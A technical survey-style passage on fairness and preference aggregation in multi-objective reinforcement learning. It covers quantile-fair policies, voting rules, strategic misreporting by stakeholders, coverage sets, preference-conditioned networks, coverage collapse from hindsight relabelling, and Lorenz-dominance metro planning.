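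To find such a policy in general, the algorithm guesses a value of $q$ and calculates the expected return that each stakeholder would need for that rank. It then solves a linear program, which computers can do quickly, to check whether any policy gives everyone their required return. If one does, the algorithm tries a higher $q$, and otherwise a lower one. If several policies reach the highest $q$, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest sum of returns. This tie-break does depend on scale, so the returns must be normalised.

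They prove that a policy with $q$ of at least $1/e$, about 37%, always exists, no matter how many stakeholders there are or how strongly they disagree. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, or centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. Each stakeholder's slice through the centroid is such a cut, whatever its direction, so every stakeholder likes the centroid at least as well as $1/e$ of all policies.

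With $\ell$ combinations of state and action, the exact guarantee is $\big(\tfrac{\ell-1}{\ell}\big)^{\ell-1}$. The courier has three combinations, so its guarantee is 4/9. Its centroid, which runs each policy a third of the time, ranks slightly higher, at 0.55, 0.50 and 0.51. The centroid is usually a poor choice because it ignores what anybody wants. Its purpose is to show that the search will always find something at least that good.

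The comparable guarantee for dividing indivisible items, such as the family heirlooms, is half as large and depends on an unproven conjecture. The guarantee for policies is stronger because a system can mix them. The proof also works only if the slices are flat, so it does not cover a stakeholder with a non-linear utility over several objectives, such as one who cares only about whichever of speed and quiet is doing worse.

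Alamdari and colleagues' printed example does not establish their claim that no better guarantee is possible. In it, each stakeholder likes exactly one action. With three actions, choosing each a third of the time gives everyone a rank of 5/9, which is above the claimed limit of 4/9. The example works if each stakeholder instead *dislikes* one action. Some stakeholder's disliked action must then be chosen at least a third of the time, so that stakeholder's rank is at most 4/9.

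The same paper adapts an older idea, the proportional veto core, which lets any share of the stakeholders veto an equal share of the policies. If 60% of the stakeholders prefer every policy in some set to the chosen one, that set can make up at most about 40% of the volume of the policy space. In the algorithm, each of the $n$ stakeholders in turn removes the policies they like least, about $1/n$ of the total volume, and the algorithm then picks a policy from what is left.

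### Approval voting and Borda count

Under $\alpha$-approval, a stakeholder approves of every policy whose rank is at least $\alpha$, and the policy with the most approvals wins. The volumetric Borda count adds up the ranks. These rules can leave one person much worse off than the max-quantile rule does:

| Rule | Days on A | Shop's utility (rank) | Office's utility (rank) | Resident's utility (rank) |
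|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 46% | 6.11 (0.60) | 5.77 (0.90) | 5.44 (0.60) |
| Borda count | 36% | 5.57 (0.45) | 5.82 (0.94) | 6.08 (0.76) |
| 80% approval | 0% | 3.60 (0) | 6.00 (1) | 8.40 (1) |

At a threshold of 80%, no policy gets all three approvals. The office and the resident both approve of any mixture of A and C that runs A on up to 32% of days. A mixture that runs A on about 62% of days also gets two approvals, from the shop and the office. In the table, ties go to the policy with the largest sum of utilities, which here is C every day, the shop's least favourite policy.

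If $\alpha$ is at most $1/e$, the guarantee above means that there is at least one policy that everyone approves of. Finding the winning policy is much harder at high thresholds. At $\alpha=1$, stakeholders approve only of policies that are optimal for them, so the rule becomes plurality voting. Alamdari and colleagues show that finding the plurality winner is at least as hard as the well-known problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no direct links between them.

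In the construction, each point in a graph represents a stakeholder, and each link represents a state with two actions, one for each stakeholder it connects. A stakeholder approves a policy only if it always takes their action. Two linked stakeholders cannot both approve the same policy, so the policy with the most approvals is the one approved by the largest group with no links between its members. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the maximum number of approvals.

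For any threshold above 7/8, finding the winner is still NP-hard. The proof encodes a logic puzzle where the aim is to satisfy as many statements as possible, each involving two true-or-false variables. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, and the probability of one of those actions represents the variable. Each stakeholder wants two such probabilities to be high. A rank above 7/8 requires them to sum to more than 1.5, so both must exceed one half and can be rounded to "true" without loss. Neither result covers thresholds between $1/e$ and 7/8.

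Whether Borda count is also NP-hard is still an open question, though Alamdari and colleagues suspect that it is. They show that a $q$-quantile fair policy always gets at least a fraction $q$ of the highest possible Borda score, since each rank is at least $q$ and none can exceed 1.

In practice, they find winners with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard method for optimisation problems that include yes-or-no variables. Approval voting needs only one such variable per stakeholder.

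### The warehouse experiment

The test is a simplified version of problems such as food inspection and pest control. An inspector watches five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or in an incident. At each step the inspector can monitor one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or monitor none. An unmonitored warehouse moves from normal to risky, and from risky to an incident, with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8.

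Each stakeholder values certain warehouses and pays a penalty when one of them has an incident. The researchers multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of stakeholders, so with ten stakeholders, one person's factor could be up to 40 times another's. They ran one version with five stakeholders, who each valued a different warehouse, and another with ten stakeholders, who each valued a random subset of the warehouses. Each result is an average over ten random instances.

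They rescaled the returns so that each stakeholder's worst policy gives 0 and their best gives 1, then scored the policies on the rescaled returns. The Gini index (a measure of inequality, not the GGF) is 0 if everyone's rescaled return is the same. Higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Gini, 5 stakeholders | Nash, 5 stakeholders | Gini, 10 stakeholders | Nash, 10 stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
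| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |

The utilitarian rule almost ignored one stakeholder. The egalitarian rule, which maximises the lowest return, also did badly. This was probably because the stakeholder with the largest penalty factor tended to look worst off, however well the inspector served them.

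Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both versions. With ten stakeholders, however, Borda count and both approval rules had higher Nash welfare, so max-quantile achieved some of that equality by lowering stakeholders' returns. The differences in Nash welfare among these four rules are small, at most 0.033 with standard errors of about 0.02.

The experiment does not show whether measuring volumes is any better than rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1. The two welfare rules maximised the raw returns, whose scales the researchers had made arbitrary, but were scored on rescaled returns. Their poor results confirm that they are sensitive to scale, which one could show without an experiment. A designer who suspected that the scales were arbitrary would normalise first, but the table includes no utilitarian or egalitarian rule that does so.

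### What a share of volume leaves out

Ranks do not measure how strongly anyone feels. On the courier's street, the office's utility ranges only from 5 to 6 and the resident's from 1.9 to 8.4, but the ranks for both run from 0 to 1. If the office barely notices the robot and the resident cannot sleep, most people would want the resident to count for more. Alamdari and colleagues could reply that comparing the two ranges is meaningful only if the units are comparable, which is the point in dispute. Their argument is strong when the system has inferred the rewards from behaviour and knows nothing else, but weaker when people can explain what is at stake for them or a doctor can measure the lost sleep.

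The ranks also depend on how the designer models the problem, so whoever writes the list of actions can tilt the result. Suppose the engineers list C as two actions, one for each side of the street, with the same speed and noise. Everyone's preferences and the returns the robot can achieve stay the same, but the triangle becomes a tetrahedron with more of its volume near C. Under the max-quantile rule, the share of days on A drops from 46% to 32%, the shop's utility falls from 6.11 to 5.38, and the resident's rises from 5.44 to 6.29.

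Large problems distort the ranks in another way. Suppose the same shop has branches on 100 streets, and the robot separately sets the probability of A rather than C on each. Almost all policies, by volume, then have an average probability close to one half, so a policy that runs A 60% of the time ranks above about 99.97% of the others for the shop. Going from 50% to 60% raises the shop's average utility by 0.55 and the policy's Borda score by half a point. Going from 60% to 100% raises the utility by another 2.2, but the Borda score by only 0.0003.

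Something similar may happen in the warehouse problem, which has 243 states. The researchers estimated each stakeholder's ranks by drawing half a million random policies and fitting a smooth curve to their returns. If few of these policies come near a stakeholder's best return, the estimated ranks near that return depend mostly on the shape of the curve.

The computation was manageable at this size. Each rule took under ten minutes, and drawing the random policies took up to two hours per instance with 20 parallel processes. But Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of states, actions and stakeholders would require better algorithms. Their method also assumes that the designer knows how the environment works, which is not true in many reinforcement learning problems.

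### When stakeholders misreport

The office can make the GGF select C, which is worth 6 to it, instead of B, which is worth 5, by overstating how much it cares about quiet. Claiming weights of (0, 1) has the same effect as the smaller exaggeration earlier. This works because the robot must keep to one policy. If the robot can mix policies, the GGF selects 40% A and 60% C whatever weights the office reports.

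Using ranks does not stop the office from gaining through the same false report. Under the max-quantile rule, the report lowers the share of days on A from 45.6% to 45.0%, and the office gains about 0.003. Under Borda count, it lowers the share from 36% to 26%, and the office gains 0.05 while the shop loses 0.56.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, suggests that no choice of voting rule will solve the problem. It covers rules that pick a winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win, either one fixed voter always gets their way or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for their framework. They add that lying would be difficult if the system learned people's rewards by watching them, since a liar would have to behave in a way that produced the false ranking they wanted. That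 defence would not apply to the office, because it only has to fill in a form.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues later proved a closely related result in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In their setting, $k$ people compare pairs of behaviours, and a system learns a linear reward function for each person. The method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by answering falsely. They show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. They prove this by turning such a method into a voting rule and applying the theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one fixed person's preferences or choose between two fixed options. Either can be very bad for everyone else.

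Existing methods are not strategyproof, as Kleine Buening and colleagues show with a simple example. One person values only the first of two features, and the other values only the second. Option *a* scores (0.5, 0.5), and option *b* scores (0.75, 0). If both answer honestly, the system picks *a*, whose total utility is 1, compared with 0.75 for *b*. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the two reported preferences for the second feature cancel out. The system then picks *b*, and the first person's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, one person can reduce average welfare almost to zero by exaggerating about a feature that nobody cares about.

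One proposal is to take the median of people's weights on each feature instead of the average. A person at one extreme cannot move the median by becoming more extreme, and the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each person answers more questions. But this guarantee holds only if the system can set every feature independently of the others. In the courier example, a policy as fast as A and as quiet as C would then be available, and all three stakeholders would choose it. The assumption therefore removes the trade-offs that make aggregation difficult.

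*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves an impossibility theorem for combining people's judgements and notes that averaging can reward misreporting. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) explains that the standard method of learning one reward function from many people's comparisons in effect performs a Borda count, and introduces training objectives that correspond to other voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who understand the hidden Borda count may have a reason to misreport, and recommends treating data collection as a mechanism design problem.

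Payments can restore the incentive to report utilities honestly. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, the system maximises the sum of reported utilities, and each person pays for the loss that their presence causes to others. On the courier's street, C has the highest sum. Without the resident, the system would choose A, which is worth 5 points more to the shop and the office together, so the resident would pay 5 for a gain of 6.5. But the payments require everyone's utility to be measured in money. This brings back the comparison that voting was meant to avoid, and a resident with little money might be unable to pay for the policy that lets them sleep.

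*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) asks less of people by looking for a lottery that meets a minimum set by each person. If each of the courier's stakeholders insists on an average utility of at least 5.5, any mixture that uses A on 35% to 44% of days and C on the rest meets everyone's minimum. The paper does not address strategic reporting, although people would have an obvious reason to overstate their minimum.

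*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives each person an equal share of the policy to assign only to the options they like best. The shop would assign its third to A, and the office and the resident would assign theirs to C. If everyone has one favourite, this is the same as drawing a ballot at random, and nobody can gain by naming a different option. The method doesn't require comparing utilities or measuring volumes. But the robot would never run B, even if all three stakeholders considered it nearly as good as their favourite and far better than the other option.

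## Learning a coverage set and checking that it covers every preference

A vote or a welfare function can only select a policy that the agent already has. The courier started with A, B and C, but a real agent must learn its policies, often before anyone knows whose preferences it will serve. It can learn and store separate policies, or train one neural network that takes any preference weights as input and adjusts its behaviour to them. An engineer may be able to prove that a stored set covers every preference, but has to test whether a network responds well to the weights it is given.

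### Optimistic linear support

There are infinitely many preference weights, so an agent cannot learn a policy for each. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) describes optimistic linear support (OLS), which picks a few weights and runs a single-objective algorithm for each.

On the courier's mixed street, OLS starts at the extreme weights. With all the weight on speed, the best policy is A, worth 10. With all of it on quiet, the best is C, worth 9. At a speed weight of $w$, A is worth $1+9w$ and C is worth $9-6w$, so they tie at 5.8 when $w=8/15$. A weight like this, where the best stored policy changes, is called a corner weight. OLS calls the algorithm there, finds nothing worth more than 5.8, and stops with A and C. It never finds B, which is worth 5 at every weight.

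OLS can ignore the weights between corners because of a theorem Hsien-Te Cheng proved in 1988. Between two neighbouring corners, the same stored policy is best throughout, so the stored value is a straight line. The best achievable value is the highest of many straight lines, one per policy, which makes it a convex curve. The gap between the curve and the line is therefore also convex, and since a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, there is no gap anywhere if there is none at the corners.

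When there are several corners, OLS starts with the one where a new policy could gain the most. Suppose the robot had a fourth policy with a return of (7, 7). The call at 8/15 would find this policy, since its value there is 7, and adding it would create new corners at speed weights of 1/3 and 2/3. After the first three calls, we would know that no policy has a speed above 10, a quiet score above 9, or a value above 7 at 8/15. Within those limits, a new policy could gain at most 0.86 at 2/3 and 0.75 at 1/3, so OLS would try 2/3 first.

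An engineer can also use these limits to stop early. After two calls on the original street, the best policy the limits allow is (10, 9), which is worth 9.53 at the corner. Stopping there would therefore lose any stakeholder with linear utility at most 3.73, although the actual loss is 0.

With two objectives, a set of $n$ policies usually takes $2n-1$ calls, $n$ to find the policies and $n-1$ to check the corners between neighbours. The search always ends if the environment is finite. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* that a finite number of deterministic policies can produce only a finite number of corners, and that their version of the search never visits the same corner twice.

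### When the solver is a learning algorithm

The proof assumes that each call returns the best policy for its weights. If every call comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the finished set does too. But deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values, doesn't guarantee any such $\varepsilon$. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) combines it with OLS, and therefore treats the possible gain at a corner only as a heuristic for choosing the next weights, not as a bound on the error. If the learner missed the (7, 7) policy at 8/15 and returned A instead, OLS would stop there and report the set as complete.

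Training a new network for every corner is also slow. Mossalam and colleagues start each network from the one trained at the nearest weights, because similar weights tend to have similar best policies. Copying every layer except the last worked better than copying the whole network, since a full copy could get stuck on the old policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) still uses this combination of OLS and deep learning.

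An agent can also do better by combining stored policies than by following any one of them. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) have the agent compare the stored policies at every step. For each action, it looks up what each policy would go on to earn and applies the current weights. It then takes the action with the highest value. With exact value estimates, the result is at least as good as the best stored policy. In a test where a submarine trades treasure against time, three stored policies were enough to reproduce the whole CCS.

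### Keeping the whole Pareto front

A Pareto-set method discards a policy only if another one dominates it, so it would keep B, but the resulting set is much larger than the CCS. Suppose the courier plans $n$ days at a time and chooses A, B or C for each day. The CCS still needs only two plans, A every day and C every day, while the Pareto front contains $2n+1$ different totals, or 11 for a five-day week. One of those 11 comes from two days of A and three of C, which was the best week under the GGF.

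Roijers and colleagues compared the sizes of the Pareto set and the CCS on randomly generated problems in which a team of agents makes one joint decision with five objectives. With 10 agents, the Pareto set had 230 members on average and the CCS had 65. With 30 agents, the Pareto set had 51,745 and the CCS had 1,575. These are not reinforcement learning problems, so the ratios may not carry over.

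Keeping convex sets became faster than keeping Pareto sets as the number of objectives grew. With 20 agents and two objectives, a method that keeps Pareto sets took 30 milliseconds, while a comparable one that keeps convex sets took 163. With eight objectives, the convex method was about three times faster than the Pareto method. The convex method has to solve small optimisation problems to decide what to discard, whereas the Pareto method needs only pairwise comparisons, so the convex method is faster only when it can discard a lot.

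OLS suits problems with few objectives. In *Efficient Methods for Multi-Objective Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Roijers (2015) reports that the number of calls is proportional to the size of the CCS for two or three objectives. With more objectives, the number of corners can grow exponentially, and he finds that methods that handle all objectives in one computation are usually faster.

The number of policies needed also depends on how the objectives conflict. If they agree, one policy suits everyone. Two are enough if the best trade-offs lie on a straight line, as the mixtures of the courier's A and C do, but a curved front needs more. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* reports how far the best policies for a range of weights lie from the closest mixture of a small stored set. In a small artificial environment, the average error fell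 from 0.186 with three policies to almost zero with 21. For a simulated hopping robot, it fell only from 0.443 with three policies to 0.231 with 15.

### One network for every preference

A preference-conditioned network takes the state and the preference weights $\mathbf{w}$ as inputs and estimates a vector return $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ for each action. During training, the algorithm draws weights at random, so the network is trained on many trade-offs and can learn to interpolate between them. A user can then steer the agent by changing $\mathbf{w}$.

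An influential early version is Envelope Q-learning, from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* by Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019). A plain update for weights $\mathbf{w}$ looks only at what the network would do next under the same $\mathbf{w}$. The envelope update also searches over other weights $\mathbf{w}'$:

$$\text{target}=\mathbf{r}+\gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*),\qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*)=\arg\max_{a',\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

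Suppose the courier's network has learned to drive like A when the speed weight is 0.9, but still drives like C when it is 0.6. At 0.6, C is worth 5.4, while the return of (10, 1) that the network learned at 0.9 is worth 6.4. The envelope update uses the better return at 0.6, so what the network learns for one stakeholder immediately helps others.

The choice of training weights matters because the network trains little on weights that are rarely drawn. Some methods draw weights uniformly. CAPQL, a widely used 2023 method, draws them from a cone around equal weights, and the 2023 method of Alegre and colleagues concentrates on corner weights.

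### Smooth trade-offs instead of sudden switches

Linear weights make the courier's behaviour jump. At a speed weight of 0.5 the best policy is C every day, and at 0.6 it is A every day. At exactly 8/15, A, C and all their mixtures tie, so the network has no single correct answer to learn. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) address this in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* by replacing the linear utility with a smooth Tchebycheff utility:

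$$u(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{w})=-\tau\log\sum_{k}\exp\!\Big(\frac{w_k(I_k-v_k)}{\tau}\Big)$$

Here $I_k$ is an upper limit on objective $k$, so $I_k-v_k$ is the policy's shortfall on that objective. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the utility depends almost entirely on the largest weighted shortfall.

For the courier, the limits are 10 for speed and 9 for quiet. With $\tau$ near zero, a speed weight of 0.5 gives a mixture that runs A on 47% of days, and a weight of 0.6 raises this to 57%. Kubo and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment, every set of positive weights has exactly one best average return, that this return changes continuously with the weights (provided no weight gets too close to zero), and that every point on the Pareto front is best for some weights.

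To find the best policy for given weights, the algorithm calculates how much a small gain on each objective would raise the utility at the current average return. It uses those amounts as temporary linear weights, improves the policy slightly, and repeats. A penalty keeps each new policy close to the last. The proofs cover exact calculation but not the neural-network version.

Even this method would never choose B, because it applies to average returns and allows random mixtures. Running A on 40% of days and C on the rest averages (5.8, 5.8), which beats B on both objectives. The weights also mean something different under the Tchebycheff utility. A customer with a linear utility and a weight of 0.6 on speed gets a utility of 6.40 from A, but only 5.97 from the mixture selected under the Tchebycheff utility with the same weight. A designer who collects linear preference weights from people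 therefore cannot use them directly as inputs to such a network.

### Hypervolume and expected utility

Researchers usually judge a set of policies by two numbers. Hypervolume is the area, or volume with more than two objectives, between the policies' returns and a reference point chosen by the researcher. Expected utility averages, over a distribution of preference weights, what each person gets when the agent follows their weights:

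$$\text{EUM}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\big]$$

For the courier, with the reference point at (0, 0) and all speed weights between 0 and 1 equally likely, they come out as follows:

| Policies | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 34 | 7.63 |
| A, B and C | 42 | 7.63 |
| A only | 10 | 5.50 |
| A single policy with return (6, 6) | 36 | 6.00 |
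| A and C, but the network confuses them | 34 | 3.87 |

The single (6, 6) policy has a larger hypervolume than A and C together, although A or C scores higher than it under about 94% of the possible weights. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reverses the ranking, giving A and C a hypervolume of 324 and the single policy 256. Hypervolume also can't be used to detect a network that drives fast when people ask for quiet and slowly when they ask for speed, because it depends only on which returns the network can produce.

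Expected utility does detect that, but adding B does not raise it, even though B matters to someone who judges a policy by its worse objective. Expected utility can also hide a neglected minority, because it is in effect the utilitarian rule applied to everyone who might use the system. Suppose the nine shops and one daytime sleeper from the earlier street example each steer the robot in turn. A network that always runs A has an expected utility of 8.38, only 7% lower than the 9.03 of a network that also offers C. But the sleeper's utility is 1.9 with the first network and 8.4 with the second.

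The measure used can affect which method looks best. In a robot-arm test by Alegre and colleagues, a rival method had higher hypervolume than their 2022 method for the first six rounds of training, but converged to a set of policies that served the test preferences less well. Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight tasks. Their own method had an average rank of 1.75 on hypervolume, against 4.25 for linear weights. On expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping error margins. These results are good evidence that their method produces a wider range of trade-offs, but much weaker evidence that it serves people better.

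### Preference coverage collapse

In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) studied a training shortcut that can leave a network able to take every preference as input but perform well on few of them.

The shortcut comes from training robots to reach a target. If a robot aims for one spot and ends up at another, the algorithm can record the second spot as the target, which turns the failure into a useful example. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026), applies the same idea to preferences in CAPQL.

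Suppose someone asks a half-trained courier robot for weights of (0.2, 0.8) on speed and quiet, but it drives fast and earns (10, 1). Hindsight relabelling replaces the requested weights with the proportions the robot achieved, about (0.91, 0.09). The relabelled record is still accurate, because the same driving earns (10, 1) whatever weights were requested. But if the robot usually drives fast early on, nearly all its training examples will have weights near (0.91, 0.09), and the network will get almost no training in driving quietly.

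Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, most of them walking, hopping or swimming robots with two or three objectives. Most of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task had 16 training runs with relabelling and 16 without. Relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 combinations, raised it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 16. The worst loss was four standard deviations, measured relative to the variation between runs rather than in units of utility. In one comparison on a hopping robot, expected utility fell from 178 to 82.

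The usual formula is flawed because it sets negative rewards to zero before it computes the proportions. If the courier's second objective were a penalty for noise, the relabelled weight on it would always be zero. On four tasks with such a penalty, between 86% and 100% of the relabelled preferences were meaningless. A corrected formula removed the harm on one of these tasks and reduced it on the other three. The 19 cases of harm are those that remained after the correction.

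#### Measuring what the network covers

Effective coverage counts the distinct trade-offs a network offers, adjusted for how many preferences each one serves. If $\rho_k$ is the share of preference weights for which trade-off $k$ is the best on offer, then

$$C=\exp\Big(-\sum_k \rho_k\ln\rho_k\Big)$$

For the courier, driving like A is best for 7/15 of the weights and driving like C for 8/15, so the measure $C$ is just under 2. If the network could only drive like A, $C$ would be 1. The other measure, abandoned preference mass, is the share of weights for which utility falls below 90% of what a network trained without relabelling provides. If the network could only drive like A, utility would fall below that threshold for every speed weight below 0.49, or 49% of the range.

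Relabelling lowered average effective coverage from 2.6 to 1.9. In the harmed combinations, it abandoned an average of 69% of the preferences. The two measures don't always move together. If the courier's network still offered both trade-offs but earned half as much from each, $C$ would stay at 2 and the abandoned share would be 100%. CAPQL showed roughly this pattern on one of the hopping robots. In the one combination that improved, coverage narrowed to a trade-off so good that few preferences did worse.

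The abandoned share tracked the harm much more closely than effective coverage did, with a correlation of −0.73. This is weak evidence about the cause because, as Bonin and colleagues acknowledge, the same returns determine both the abandoned share and expected utility. The name "coverage collapse" also does not fit the hopping robot very well, since it lost value for every preference.

#### Finding the cause

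The experiments that varied the relabelling are more convincing. On the same robot, relabelling a quarter or half of the records did not hurt performance. Relabelling three quarters lowered it by about half a standard deviation, and relabelling all of them lowered it by 3.5. A minority of original requests seems to be enough to keep the network trained across the whole range.

Noisy records do not explain the harm, because averaging over the rest of each run, which gives a steadier estimate of what the robot achieved, recovered only 7% of the loss. The networks also fitted the relabelled preferences better than the original ones in 34 of the 36 combinations, so they were learning the wrong range of preferences well. Falling over increased the harm, because a robot that falls after a few steps has achieved almost nothing that reflects a trade-off, but two robots that never fall were also among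 the most harmed.

The result may apply to fewer systems than it first appears. Bonin and colleagues write that the algorithm stores each relabelled record alongside the original, which would leave half the records unchanged. But their experiment found that leaving half unchanged was harmless, so relabelling at full strength must in practice have replaced the originals. A system that keeps both could well be safe.

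Their remedy blends the two sets of weights, taking 75% from the request and 25% from what the robot achieved. The courier's record would then have weights of about (0.38, 0.62). With this one setting, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations recovered, and the average abandoned share in the harmed combinations fell from 69% to 6%. The combination that had benefited improved further, and one that relabelling had not affected got worse. In most cases, though, the blend only restores performance to its level without relabelling, which an engineer could achieve by leaving relabelling out.

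### What a coverage guarantee promises

A complete CCS guarantees each stakeholder with linear utility a policy that is as good for them as any other. When several stakeholders share one robot, the guarantee has to hold for the system utility. It holds for the GGF, even when the set is only approximately complete, if everyone's utility is linear and the robot may mix policies. This is because the GGF is the lowest of several weighted sums of the stakeholders' utilities, and each sum is equivalent to a single set of linear weights on the objectives. If, for every choice of linear weights, the stored set has a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the minimax theorem implies that some mixture of the stored policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible GGF of average returns.

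Without mixing, the guarantee fails, because the CCS leaves out B, the single policy with the highest GGF. If the robot must keep to one policy, a designer who plans to use the GGF needs the Pareto front, even if every stakeholder's utility is linear.

A trained network has no such guarantee, so someone must test it on many preferences. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives and 1,001 for five. With ten objectives, one for each value in Schwartz's theory, there are 92,378. Bonin and colleagues tested at most three objectives, so their results don't show whether collapse is more common with ten.

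No test reveals a missing objective either. A robot trained only on speed and quiet could still block the wheelchair user's way every morning, even if its Pareto front were complete, had the highest possible hypervolume and covered every preference between those two objectives.

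## Metro planning for several population groups: coverage sets limited to fair policies

The Pareto front is the safest set of policies to store, but it can grow very quickly with the number of objectives, and it includes policies that few people would call fair. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) propose storing only the policies that pass a fairness test. Their main application is planning a metro line, with one objective for each population group. The latest version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026.

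### Lorenz dominance

The test compares policies by running totals of people's utilities, starting with the worst-off person. Economists compare income distributions in the same way. With utilities sorted from lowest to highest, the Lorenz vector is

$$L(\mathbf{u})=\Big(u_{(1)},\ u_{(1)}+u_{(2)},\ \dots,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{(i)}\Big)$$

A policy Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. On the courier's mixed street, the Lorenz vectors are:

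| Policy | Worst-off person | Two worst-off people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 7.4 | 16.5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 3.6 | 9.6 | 18 |

C beats A in every column, so A is removed. B beats C in the first two columns but loses in the third, so the fair set is B and C. No policy Pareto-dominates A, since the shop gets 9.1 from A and at most 5 from the others. Lorenz dominance can still remove A because it ignores who gets which utility.

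A Pareto-dominated policy is always Lorenz-dominated as well, so the fair set is part of the Pareto front. Lorenz dominance also has the three properties that Siddique, Weng and Zimmer required of a fair rule in 2020. They noted that the GGF is a weighted sum of the entries of the Lorenz vector:

$$\text{GGF}_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{u})=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(w_k-w_{k+1})\,L_k(\mathbf{u}),\qquad w_{n+1}=0$$

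The courier's GGF weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give differences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so B scores 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.00, as before. GGF weights never increase from the lowest utility to the highest, so no difference is negative, and a Lorenz-dominated policy can't have a higher GGF score than the policy that dominates it, whatever the weights. The same is true of the sum, the minimum, Nash welfare and every other p-mean with $p$ up to 1.

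The fair set is thus a coverage set for welfare functions. It contains a best policy for whichever of these functions the people on the street agree on, as long as their utilities stay the same.

The "fair" set can still include very unequal policies. If one policy has the highest total utility, the test always keeps it, however unequal it is, because the last entry of a Lorenz vector is the total and no other policy matches it there. Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge this with the vectors (8, 0) and (3, 4). Their Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 7), so neither dominates the other.

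The Lorenz test can still shrink a set greatly. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions, each of which gives a reward to one of two groups, and the rewards are worth 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 512. All 1,024 possible totals, from (0, 1023) to (1023, 0), are on the Pareto front, but only (511, 512) and (512, 511) pass the Lorenz test. Michailidis and colleagues use a similar problem to show how fast a Pareto front can grow, though they add that a Lorenz set can also grow exponentially in theory.

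### Planning a metro line

The simulator divides a city into a grid of equal cells. The agent starts in a fixed cell and extends the metro line one cell at a time, in any of eight directions. Its reward for each group is the additional share of that group's travel demand that each extension meets. Xi'an has 841 cells of one square kilometre, and a run lasts 20 steps. Amsterdam has 1,645 smaller cells, and a run lasts 10 steps.

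The demand figures for Xi'an come from a month of location data from 25 million mobile phones. The researchers had no such data for Amsterdam, so they estimated demand from a general law relating trips to distance and to how often people visit a place. In both cities, they sorted the cells by average house price and divided them into two to ten equal-sized groups. Everyone in a cell belongs to the same group, so a poor household in an expensive area counts as part of a rich one.

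Measuring each group's benefit as a share of its own demand puts all the groups on one scale. Lorenz dominance needs a common scale because it compares people's utilities directly. For example, if the shop on the courier's street doubled its utilities, the fair set would change from B and C to A and C.

### The Lorenz Conditioned Network

The learning algorithm, the Lorenz Conditioned Network (LCN), adapts the Pareto Conditioned Network (PCN), which Reymond and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network takes as input the current state, the desired number of steps and the desired return for each group, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. A planner can therefore request a particular balance between the groups and use the network to build a line intended to achieve it.

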